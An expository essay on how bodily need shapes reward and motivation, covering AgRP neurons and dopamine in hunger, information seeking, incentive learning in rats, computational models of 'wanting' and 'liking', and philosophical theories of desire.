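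Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, worked out much of the route from hunger to dopamine. They put an artificial receptor in mice's AgRP neurons so that a drug could switch them on, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Without food present, switching on the neurons did not raise the dopamine level, although brief dopamine events became slightly more frequent. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual.

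To find out why, the team activated AgRP neurons in some mice and examined slices of their brains an hour later. Dopamine neurons constantly receive small inhibitory signals from other cells. These arrived 1.32 times a second on average in the control mice and 0.62 times in the stimulated mice, a reduction of 53%. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 31 cells in 12 mice, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters. Excitatory signals did not change. So AgRP neurons reduce the inhibition of dopamine neurons rather than making them fire.

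Less inhibition did not increase the response to everything. The response to cocaine became smaller, and the response to a plastic tube seemed to shrink too, though not significantly. An unfamiliar chocolate pellet produced only a modest response on the first day and a much larger one after the mice had eaten it, so hunger apparently amplifies what an animal has learned about a food. In mice that were actually hungry, switching off AgRP neurons greatly reduced the response to food.

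Bacharach and colleagues suggest two reasons the effect is limited to food. AgRP neurons may influence dopamine neurons that respond only to food, or they may change how signals about food reach neurons that respond to rewards of all kinds. In either case, the weaker response to cocaine resembles the competition between needs in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, where a large energy deficit lowers the value of rewards that do not reduce it.

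AgRP neurons send fibres to many parts of the brain. The team stimulated six of these pathways one at a time:

| Target of the AgRP fibres | More eating? | Larger dopamine response to food? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraventricular hypothalamus | Yes | Yes, the largest |
| Paraventricular thalamus | Yes | Slightly |
| Lateral hypothalamus | Yes | No |
| Central amygdala | No | No |
| Periaqueductal grey | No | No |
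| Parabrachial nucleus | No | No |

The main route from the AgRP neurons to the dopamine neurons runs through the paraventricular hypothalamus, which researchers knew mostly for regulating how much an animal eats. Blocking the AgRP fibres there weakened both the dopamine response and the eating. The lateral hypothalamus had been the obvious candidate because it has a large and well-studied connection to the dopamine neurons.

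AgRP neurons can release several substances, so the researchers infused this region with three drugs, each imitating one of them. Only the drug that imitated neuropeptide Y (NPY) increased dopamine and eating. NPY inhibits cells that carry a receptor called Y1, and inhibiting these cells directly also increased both. So when hunger activates AgRP neurons, they release NPY, which inhibits the Y1 cells and leaves the dopamine neurons less inhibited. The researchers did not trace the connection between the Y1 cells and the dopamine neurons.

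The dopamine response also affected how much the mice ate. Silencing the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced eating over the following half hour, but silencing them from minute 10 to minute 15 had no effect. When the researchers silenced them only as a mouse approached the food, the mouse approached just as often but ate less.

These results help explain why mice behave as though AgRP activity is unpleasant, yet the same activity acts as a reward when they can eat. Bacharach and colleagues conclude that the need for food is unpleasant but makes eating far more rewarding, because the extra dopamine comes only with food.

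In Keramati and Gutkin's model, hunger can be bad for an animal and still make food more rewarding, because the badness of a state depends on the drive, while the reward from a meal depends on the change in drive. An animal with a deficit of 27 has a drive of 81, which is a bad state, and seven units of food are worth 26.7 to it because its drive is so high. The animal still gains nothing by starving itself to make a later meal more rewarding. Going from the set point to a deficit of 27 gives a total reward of −81, and eating back to the set point gives 81, which is worth less because it comes later and is discounted.

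### Wanting to know

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and that extending it to novelty and the company of others is difficult. Information is a good test case because the body cannot sense it as it senses food, as the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* points out.

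Monkeys will choose to find out early whether juice is coming, even though knowing does not get them more of it, according to *A neural network for information seeking*. *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether mice do the same. Thirsty mice chose between two ports, each of which gave water on a quarter of trials after a ten-second wait. Both ports gave off an odour at the start of the wait, but only one port's odours revealed whether water would come.

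The mice chose the informative port on 68% of trials, and most followed it when the researchers swapped the two sides. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* that the figure was 78% in the version of the study published in July 2026. The mice kept choosing information when it meant giving up 4 to 6 microlitres of water, more than half of what they could expect to get.

An ordinary TD agent would value the two ports equally. If water is worth 1 and the wait is ignored, the odour that signals water is worth 1 and the odour that rules it out is worth 0. The first odour appears a quarter of the time, so the informative port is worth 0.25. The other port's odours always mean a 25% chance of water, so that port is worth 0.25 too. Something other than water must therefore be rewarding the mice.

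Uncertainty could be the missing variable, with a set point of zero. A 25% chance of water carries 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The informative port removes it at the start of the wait, and the other port removes it only when the water comes or doesn't. With γ = 0.9 per second, removing it at once is worth 0.81 and removing it ten seconds later is worth 0.28, so the informative port is better by 0.53. If the wait lasts only a second, the advantage shrinks to 0.08. Similarly, the mice's preference weakened as the researchers shortened the wait, and disappeared somewhere between one and four seconds.

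But a drive to reduce uncertainty cannot fully explain curiosity. An animal with only this drive would avoid anything it did not understand, whereas Harlow's monkeys sought out puzzles. The drive also doesn't explain why people give extra weight to news they expect to be good, since the size of the uncertainty is the same whether the news is good or bad. The preference for longer waits could also arise because a mouse that knows water is coming has more time to look forward to it.

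The informative port also let the mice avoid a pointless wait, since they nearly always left early when the odour ruled out water. Bussell and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often a mouse left early and how much it preferred information. But the mice left on almost every such trial, so their rates of leaving varied little and a correlation would be hard to detect.

Whatever makes information rewarding, the brain seems to combine its value with that of other rewards. Bussell and colleagues found that some neurons in the mouse's orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, responded to odours that predicted information, and others to odours that predicted water, with some overlap. Their best model of the mice's choices also used two Rescorla–Wagner learners, one for information and one for water. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations*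 reports that the lateral habenula, a small structure that helps control the dopamine neurons, combines the two kinds of value. Activity there also influences which option an animal chooses. The brain can therefore value information on the same scale as juice without needing a bodily deficit to make information rewarding.

Bodily need does affect another kind of curiosity. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (Kamath, Lodder and colleagues, 2025) reports that hungry mice spent more time investigating an unfamiliar object than well-fed mice did. They approached it no more often but stayed longer and were less careful to keep their tails away from it. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where it responds to threats, normally rises as a mouse retreats from such an object. The rise was smaller in hungry mice, and restoring it artificially made them explore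 less.

Activating AgRP neurons in well-fed mice had the same effects as hunger, so these neurons can raise the dopamine response to food in one part of the striatum and lower the response to possible danger in another. Both changes would help a hungry animal find food. Hunger seems to adjust curiosity rather than create it, since well-fed mice also explored the object.

### The need for company

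The desire for social contact resembles hunger more closely than the desire for information does. Mice that have lived alone seek more contact when they rejoin other mice, then gradually lose interest, as a hungry animal does during a meal. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described two groups of neurons that could regulate this, both in the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is isolated, and the other when it rejoins its companions. Without touch, the mice's desire for contact was not satisfied.

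Touch may play the part in social contact that taste plays in eating, by quickly signalling that the animal is getting what it lacks. But it is less clear what the animal lacks. Glucose has a level in the blood whether or not the brain tracks it, while a shortage of company may exist only as the brain's record of how much contact the animal has had. If Keramati and Gutkin's formula applies to such a record, h no longer has to be a state of the body, and drive reduction loses some of what attracted Hull to it. An experimenter could still measure time spent alone and use it to predict how rewarding contact will be. Curiosity has no comparable measure, because nobody knows how long a mouse can go without new information.

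### Reward as saved energy

Company would still meet a bodily need if it worked by changing the body's use of energy. In *A metabolic framework for reward* (2026), Cohen and Atzil propose that all rewards work this way. On their account, dopamine increases the body's activity, including breathing, digestion and immune defence, to deal with a demand, rather than signalling reward or errors in predicting it. Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, calm the body once it has dealt with the demand. We feel the rise in energy use as motivation and the fall as relief.

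Cohen and Atzil define two measurable quantities. Metabolic effort is how far a bodily response rises above its normal level, added up over time. Metabolic gain is how much learning reduces that effort. Suppose a meal raises blood glucose by four units for three hours, an effort of 12. If the body learns to release insulin just before the meal, the rise might be three units for two hours, an effort of 6. The gain is 6, and it reinforces the early release of insulin.

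Effort in this sense is close to the total deviation that Keramati and Gutkin's agent minimizes, so the two theories predict much of the same behaviour. The metabolic theory also covers things like arguments, music and strangers, because they too can raise the heart rate. On this theory, friends are rewarding because they help the body settle. Early information could also save energy, if a mouse that knows no water is coming can stop preparing to drink.

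The theories disagree most clearly about dopamine. When a trained monkey does not get the juice it expects, its dopamine neurons fire less. If dopamine signalled an unexpected rise in effort, there would be no obvious reason for it to drop when the monkey's need remains unmet. In experiments by Bacharach and colleagues, hunger neurons alone did not raise dopamine levels. Cohen and Atzil could answer that those mice were not short of energy, because the researchers had only imitated the hunger signal. A fairer test would be to measure dopamine in fasted mice before any food or food cue appears.

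Opioids are also a problem for the theory, in which they suppress behaviour once a need is met. Drugs that activate opioid receptors can make animals eat more and work harder for food, and drugs that block the receptors do the reverse. Cohen and Atzil suggest that one response may trigger another, so that opioids first calm an animal after a threat and dopamine then makes it hungry. That could be true in some cases, but if the theory allows enough such sequences, it could explain opioids either increasing or suppressing behaviour.

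A more decisive experiment would separate dopamine from its effects on the body. Stimulating dopamine neurons can make a rat learn about a cue it would otherwise ignore. An experimenter could repeat this while using a drug to block the nerves that speed up the heart and other organs. The rat should learn less if dopamine drives learning through the body, but just as much if the prediction-error account is right.

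An experimenter could also offer animals two foods with the same taste and calories, one of which disturbs blood glucose for longer. Cohen and Atzil's theory predicts that the animals will come to prefer the food that disturbs it for less time, and that the measured difference in effort will predict how strongly they prefer it. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts the same preference if the brain learns the foods' true effects, but no preference if it relies on taste alone. The choice by itself would therefore not distinguish the theories, so the experimenter would also have to record dopamine. Dopamine should come to respond more to a cue for the food with the shorter disturbance if it carries a prediction error, and more to a cue for the other food if it signals effort.

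## How a change of need alters learned wants

Hunger makes food more rewarding to an animal as it eats. But an animal often has to decide whether to pursue a reward before tasting it, when it meets a signal for the reward or has a chance to work for it. If its needs have changed since it last had the reward, the value it learned may be wrong. Two lines of experiments on rats seem to conflict on whether an animal can correct that value before tasting the reward again.

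### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the cage walls. One lever came out with a distinctive sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, which made the rats gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall predicted a squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats got the liquids regardless of what they did. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

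After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of a severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

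While the salt lever was still out, more than 80% of the rats also began to lick as they do after a pleasant taste, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. When the researchers brought the salt water back later that day, the rats responded to it with pleasure, but the lever did not become more attractive. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever.

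In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons that have recently been active. Fos in the VTA rose by more than 450% when rats short of salt saw the salt lever, but the shortage alone caused no significant rise there. Activating hunger neurons likewise affects dopamine mainly when food is present.

### Sugar water that thirsty rats did not favour

In the late 1980s Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other produced dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull without getting anything. Only sugar water relieves thirst, so the rats had good reason to favour the action that used to produce it. Rats that had earlier consumed both foods while thirsty did favour that action, but the others showed no preference.

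Dickinson and his colleagues call this incentive learning, which means finding out by experience how good an outcome is in a given bodily state. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested whether a change in the level of a single need also requires it. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half of them while very thirsty and half after they had had all the water they wanted. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while very thirsty. In the final test, half were still thirsty and half were not, and the lever produced nothing:

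| State when first drinking the solution | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had already tried the solution when they were not thirsty. Those without this experience kept pressing. The differences among the other three groups were not statistically significant.

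In another experiment, 36 rats earned one solution by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. Each rat had drunk one of the solutions while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. The cage had been equally associated with both solutions, so the rats must have connected each action with its own outcome.

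Rats sometimes appear not to need incentive learning. Some researchers found that thirsty rats favoured the right action at once when the sugar water was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk while thirsty.

### Why stored values fail

Temporal-difference learning cannot explain the salt experiment with a single stored value for the lever. Suppose strong salt is worth −1 to a normal rat and 1 to a rat short of salt, and training has brought the lever's value to −1. When the lever first comes out after the rat becomes short of salt, its value is still −1, so the rat should back away. Showing the lever without salt would not make it attractive either, because the error each time is at most 0 − (−1) = 1, which moves the value toward 0 but never past it. The value could become positive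 only if the rat tasted the salt while short of it.

Including the salt shortage in the state does not solve the problem. "Lever while short of salt" would be a new state, and the most similar state the rats know is the one in which the lever led to something disgusting. The rats might have learned something from once eating slightly salty food while slightly short of salt, but that would have to outweigh what they learned from 50 squirts of brine.

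Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that ordinary planning, which relies on remembered values, also fails to explain the salt experiment. A planner could predict that salt follows the lever, but it would value the salt from past experience, and all past experience of strong salt was bad. The same method explains the thirsty rats very well, because they could predict sugar water but had learned its worth only when they were hungry.

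### Rescaling a learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way for the body to change a cue's pull without new learning. Incentive salience is Berridge's term for the quality that makes a cue or reward attractive and hard to ignore, and he also calls it "wanting". In the model, the brain leaves the learned values alone and works out the "wanting" afresh each time the animal meets the cue:

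"wanting" = (r adjusted by κ) + γ × V(next)

The factor κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and brain. It is 1 when that state is the same as during training, above 1 when the need has grown and below 1 when it has shrunk. Each need has its own κ, which affects only the cues for that need's reward. The model usually multiplies r by κ, but when a reward changes from bad to good or the reverse, it adds log κ to r instead.

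Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second case with a learned value of −1.3 for a cue that comes just before something unpleasant. If κ rises to 2, the cue is worth −1.3 + 0.69 = −0.61, so the animal still avoids it. If κ rises to 5, the cue is worth −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the animal approaches it. Multiplying −1.3 by 5 would make the cue more repellent. Multiplying by a negative number would make it attractive, but would also turn the worst of several salt solutions into the best, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

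When κ multiplies the reward, its effect on a cue's value depends on how close the cue is to the reward. Suppose one cue leads to a second cue, which leads at once to sugar worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the learned values of the two cues are 0.9 and 1. If κ is 3, the second cue's value rises to 3 × 1 = 3. The first cue's value stays at 3 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because no reward comes directly after it and the model uses the second cue's stored value of 1.

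Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in rats that had learned such a sequence. They then gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month and recorded from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Neurons in these rats responded relatively more to the second cue, and an injection of amphetamine just before the test had a similar effect. Neurons signalling learned prediction should have responded most to the first cue, and neurons signalling pleasure should have responded most to the sugar.

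The version that adds log κ gives no such clear prediction. If a tone came before the salt lever, its learned value would be 0.9 × −1.3 = −1.17. Taken literally, the formula adds 1.61 to the tone as well, making it worth 0.44, slightly more than the lever. So even in the case it was meant to explain, the model needs another rule for how κ fades with distance. It also needs a way to match the lever with the κ for salt, because a stored value of −1.3 could belong to a cue for salt, illness or an electric shock.

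### Predicting the taste

Dayan and Berridge propose that the lever brings to mind the salty taste it predicts, and that the brain evaluates this taste according to the body's present condition, much as it would evaluate real salt on the tongue. This is a model-based prediction, but it applies to a Pavlovian cue rather than to the choice of an action. When a rat decides whether to press a lever for sugar water, its planning may rely on how good sugar water was the last time, so the rat has to taste it again to update that value.

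This explanation puts no fixed limit on the delay between cue and outcome. If a tone predicts the lever and the lever predicts salt, an animal that can think through both steps should approach the tone as well. Whether the animal is responding to a cue or choosing an action matters more than the delay.

A more recent explanation does without planning. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suggest that the brain learns an ordinary TD value for each type of reward and adds them up according to current need:

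V = m(food) × V(food) + m(water) × V(water) + m(salt) × V(salt) + ...

Each m is the weight of a need. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and no other value. If the weight for salt is −1 in a normal rat and rises to 1 in a rat short of salt, the lever's total value changes from −1 to 1 at once, and the sugar lever's value stays the same. Stored values can therefore explain the salt experiment if the rat stores a separate value for each need.

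For this to work, dopamine neurons should differ in which type of reward they respond to. Millidge and colleagues looked at older recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to cues for juice and others to cues for banana. The sample is small, but the finding fits a proposal by some defenders of the prediction-error account that each reward has its own prediction error.

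The thirsty rats are a bigger problem for this model. During training, the lever for sugar water should have gained both a food value and a water value, and the chain for pellets only a food value. As soon as thirst raised the weight of water, the rats should have favoured the lever. Assuming that a rat learns the water value of a drink only while thirsty would not solve the problem, because the rats in the salt experiment had never been short of salt and so, by the same rule, should have learned no salt value.

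### Innate circuits that use learned predictions

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make artificial intelligence safer, divides the brain into two subsystems. The first, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns from experience. The second, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits that track the state of the body but hold little information about the world.

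The learning subsystem sends two kinds of prediction to the innate subsystem. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which is close to value in reinforcement learning. The other is a set of perhaps hundreds of narrow predictions of bodily events, such as a salty taste, nausea or salivation. An innate circuit can then follow a rule like "if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, this is good". In the salt experiment, the lever triggers the same prediction of salt as before, but the innate circuit responds to it differently now that the rat is short of salt. The rat does not have to learn that salt is good for it, just as it does not have to learn that salt tastes good when it needs some.

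Byrnes proposes that the narrow predictions fade quickly when there is a delay, a distraction or another step before the outcome, while the general estimate reaches much further ahead. A thirsty rat looking at the lever for sugar water is too far from drinking for its innate circuits to receive the narrow predictions. It has only the general estimate, which it learned without ever drinking sugar water while thirsty.

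Dickinson has described a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. The thought of watermelon had sent him out to look for it but apparently hadn't triggered the nausea that should have stopped him.

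### The flap in front of the food

The explanations differ about what should change before the animal has tasted the outcome in its new state:

| Explanation | What changes at once |
|---|---|
| One stored TD value | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues, multiplying version | The cue just before the reward |
| Dayan and Berridge | Cues at any distance the animal can predict, but not planned actions |
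| Millidge and colleagues | Cues and actions at any distance |
| Byrnes | Cues and actions close to the outcome, less so with each extra step |

Balleine had unintentionally tested this in 1992. His rats pressed a lever for food and then pushed open a flap to reach it. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the lever as often as before but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The change in hunger altered how often the rats opened the flap, one step from the food, without any incentive learning, but they needed incentive learning before it altered how often they pressed the lever, two steps away.

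The flap might just have smelled of food, but Balleine and others later removed it and trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. When the rats were full, they immediately did less of the second action but not of the first. They did less of the first only if they had tried the pellets while full.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found the same pattern when they made sugar water unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Half of their 16 rats got a sickening injection right after working for the sugar water, and the rest got it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar water. The next day, the first group did the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. Half the rats pressed before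 pulling and half pulled before pressing, so the difference depended on the action's place in the sequence, not the type of action. In another experiment, rats that drank the sugar water again after the illness also cut back on the first action.

Robert Rescorla had reported that rats need no incentive learning after a single illness, even for lever pressing. But his cages had no flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the food. When Balleine removed the flap from his own cages, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to a change in hunger.

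These results count against Millidge and colleagues' model as it stands, because the model would also change the value of the first action. They also count against a strict division between cues and actions. Dayan and Berridge could reply that an action close to food partly depends on Pavlovian responses, which is how Balleine and colleagues interpret their results. The multiplying version of the κ model fits if it also applies to actions. With κ at 0.2 in a rat that is full, the flap's value would fall from 1 to 0.2 while the lever's would stay at 0.9. Byrnes's proposal fits best, but he knew about the flap when he made it, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

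An intervening step seems to explain the difference better than a few seconds of waiting does. In the 2005 experiment, rats most often performed the second action within two seconds of the first. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds before the squirt came, yet it still became attractive at once. Researchers could test this explanation by putting a second cue between the salt lever and the salt and seeing whether the lever still attracted rats on its first appearance.

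The difference between salt and thirst is not the explanation either. In 1968 E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf found that rats suddenly short of salt pressed a lever that had once produced salt water, even though they had never needed salt before. This looks like a change in an action without incentive learning, but in 1983 Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas found that such rats pressed just as much if the lever had produced plain water and they had received the salt water without pressing. Being in a place where salt had been available made the rats more active, and they pressed the lever as part of that activity.

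### Habits under a new need

Incentive learning matters only if the animal is thinking of the outcome, so a change of need should affect habits differently.

Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014), in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, trained hungry rats to press for sugar water over 15 sessions and then tested some of them thirsty. Sugar water is useful in both states, and the two groups drank equal amounts when it was freely available, but the thirsty rats pressed less. In a second experiment, rats trained while neither hungry nor thirsty pressed for either sugar water or sugar pellets. Making them thirsty did not change how much they pressed for either, although they drank more sugar water when it was freely available.

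Niv and colleagues conclude that a need affects habits in two ways that don't depend on the outcome. A strong need makes an animal more active in general, as Hull proposed. Any change of state also makes the situation less like the one in which the animal formed the habit, which weakens the response. The two effects may have cancelled each other out in the second experiment, but that is hard to confirm from an absence of change. The first experiment used only 13 rats.

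### "Wanting" without "liking"

The salt-deprived rats came to "want" the lever and to "like" the salt at the same time. The two usually go together, and most experiments can't separate them because they measure how much an animal eats or how hard it works. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, separated them by removing nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt study.)

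Researchers injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Many of the rats stopped eating, even with food within reach, and would have starved without tube feeding. They could still walk, chew and swallow. The researchers squirted sugar solution into the mouths of the 12 rats that ate nothing on their own throughout the main tests. These rats stuck out their tongues and licked their paws as often as normal rats did, and more often when the solution was stronger. They also gaped at bitter quinine, as normal rats do. Even the three rats that had lost more than 99% of their dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens and the upper striatum still showed the pleasure reactions to sugar.

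Rats without a working forebrain also make these movements, so they could be mere reflexes. To test this, the researchers paired a new sweet taste with illness three times. The dopamine-depleted rats switched from pleasure to disgust reactions, as the control rats did. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected cannot learn this switch, so the reactions in the depleted rats still depended on the forebrain.

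Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" but not for "liking" or for learning new likes and dislikes. The claim about learning goes further than the evidence. The rats learned that something had become worse, and the paper leaves open whether they could have learned that something had become better. Their learning also changed a reaction of the mouth, which is different from learning which action to choose.

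Electrical stimulation separates wanting and liking in the opposite direction, by making rats eat without making the food taste better. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their brains, and many people took this as a sign of intense pleasure. Rats will also work for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which makes many of them eat eagerly. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein recorded the rats' reactions to tastes during this stimulation, they found no more signs of "liking" than without it, and if anything more signs of disgust.

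Self-stimulation could therefore reflect "wanting" with little pleasure. The prediction-error account also explains it without pleasure, but on that account the effect should appear more slowly, because the learned value of pressing rises only with repeated presses, while "wanting" can rise as soon as dopamine activity does.

The same contrast applies to addiction. In Terry Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory (1993), repeated use of drugs such as cocaine makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues, and this change can last long after withdrawal. Suppose a drug cue has a learned value of 1 in the κ model. If κ rises from 1 to 3, the user "wants" the drug three times as much, even though it feels no better. She may correctly expect little pleasure from it and sincerely wish to stop.

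Zhang and colleagues' amphetamine experiment supports part of this theory. Their rats learned about the sugar cues before receiving any amphetamine, so the drug had not taught them that the cues were better than they had thought. But the experiment tested rats' responses to a cue for sugar, and human addiction also involves habit, distress and circumstances. The theory's boldest claim is that someone can crave a drug that has become unpleasant. The salt experiment makes this more believable because the rats pursued a cue for something that had always disgusted them. However, they also "liked" the salt once they tasted it.

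### "Liking" as an early estimate

If "wanting" makes animals act, it is not obvious why they also need "liking". In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), Dayan proposes a role for it within reinforcement learning. Food ultimately matters for its nutritional value, but the gut takes a long time to measure this, which makes the credit-assignment problem worse. "Liking" the taste of a food gives the animal a quick estimate of its value, which the gut can correct later.

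Dayan represents the estimate by φ (phi), a number attached to each state, and adds its change to the TD error. Without discounting, this gives:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose a rat searches a place where it finds sweet food three times in ten, and the gut registers a benefit of 1 ten steps after the rat tastes it. With ordinary TD learning, the place's value doesn't change until the rat has found food about ten times. Let φ be 1 from the first taste until the gut registers the benefit, and 0 otherwise. The first time the rat finds food, the error is 0 + (1 − 0) + 0 − 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the place's value immediately rises to 0.1. When the benefit arrives, φ drops back to 0. The estimate was correct, so the error is 1 + (0 − 1) + 0 − 0 = 0.

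If the morsel contains only saccharin, the rat gets the same early boost, but no benefit follows. The error at the end is then 0 + (0 − 1) + 0 − 0 = −1. Over later meals, this negative error spreads back to earlier steps and cancels the early gain. Because φ subtracts at the end what it added at the start, it can speed up learning without permanently changing what the animal values. The bonus for tasty food in Keramati and Gutkin's model has no such correction, and their agent keeps overeating.

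Dayan's claim about overeating can be tested because researchers can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. According to Dayan, such experiments suggest that the gut's response matters more than taste for how much animals come to consume. Signals from the gut reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve, which fits the idea that "wanting" follows long-run worth. If a drug acts directly on the later signal from the gut, an animal could "want" the drug strongly even though the early estimate of its worth is low.

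The dopamine-depleted rats also fit this account. Their quick estimate still affected their mouth movements, but Dayan thinks "liking" influences choices through dopamine, which they almost entirely lacked. The account doesn't fully explain the salt experiment, where the rats licked in response to a metal lever before tasting any salt. Their estimate of salt must therefore have already changed with their need, and the lever alone could trigger it. An innate φ for salt could change with the body's need, but the rats would still have to know that the lever meant salt.

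## Which part of the system is the desire?

Someone who wants tea usually makes some, looks forward to it and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential to desire. In a reinforcement learner, different parts are responsible for these effects, and one part can be active without another. An agent can have a policy of doing something that brings no reward, or expect a reward that never comes. A philosopher who uses the model to explain desire therefore has to choose which part to identify with desire.

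### Four candidates

The most widely held theory identifies desire with a disposition to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the simplest version is that an organism desires a state of affairs p, such as drinking tea, if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. This version implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The philosopher Michael Smith's version avoids this by adding a belief. The organism must be "disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about p".

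The simple version identifies desire with the policy. Smith's version does so only when the policy depends on what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, as a model-based agent's does. If overtrained rats press a lever for spoiled pellets out of habit, on Smith's theory their pressing is not evidence that they want the pellets.

Timothy Schroeder identified desire with reward in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Ten years later, Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* based a theory of good will and virtue on the same idea. They define having an intrinsic desire that P as constituting P as a reward. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and a reward is anything that triggers reinforcement learning, even if the person did not work for it or notice it. For example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner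 smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that strengthens the step, Juan wanted the smile or something it stood for, such as approval. The theory identifies his desire with r, or more exactly with the lasting arrangement in his brain that makes r positive when his partner approves, which he has even when he is asleep.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) instead identifies desire with predicted reward. A person desires P if her "expected reward stream" predicts that P will be rewarding. This stream is the reward system's running estimate of coming reward, which is close to value and separate from her beliefs. In the earlier example of a cue, a delay and then food, Arpaly and Schroeder would locate the desire in whatever makes r equal 1 when the food arrives, while Pober would locate it in whatever gives the cue its value of 0.9. The desire is still for the food, because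 the cue matters only as a sign of it.

Other philosophers identify desire with pleasure. In a simple version, an organism desires p if it is disposed to be pleased when p seems true and displeased when p seems false. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that desires are episodes of pleasure, and that these episodes are the same thing as the release of dopamine by the reward system. The model has no quantity for feelings, but if dopamine carries the TD error, Morillo's desires would be positive values of δ, and a monkey would get no pleasure from juice it fully expected. Rats with almost no dopamine still react to sugar as if they liked it, which counts against her view.

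In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers defends the more recent theory that wanting something means representing it as pleasant. When someone imagines doing something, her brain's valuation networks respond with pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of what she imagines. He thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals the arrival of sugar or fat. In the model's terms, such a desire is closer to value than to reward, because the brain evaluates the action in advance.

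### Desire as a natural kind

Schroeder and Morillo developed their theories by treating desire as a natural kind, a category whose real nature scientists have to discover, rather than by asking what people mean by "desire". Arpaly and Schroeder compare desire to water, whose essence turned out to be something unfamiliar, H2O.

Pober, who uses the same method, traces it to Paul Griffiths's work on emotion in the 1990s. A philosopher starts with the effects that everyone associates with desire, chiefly intentional action, and looks for what produces them in the brain. If a single system produces them in much the same way across people, or even species, desires are states of that system. If several unrelated systems produce them, scientists should stop using the term "desire". Griffiths reached the second conclusion about "emotion" because he thought basic emotions such as anger depend on different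 mechanisms from more complex ones.

On this approach, a desire could exist without any of its familiar effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can seem strange. On Schroeder's theory, an organism could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding cloudy ones or being moved to act on the desire.

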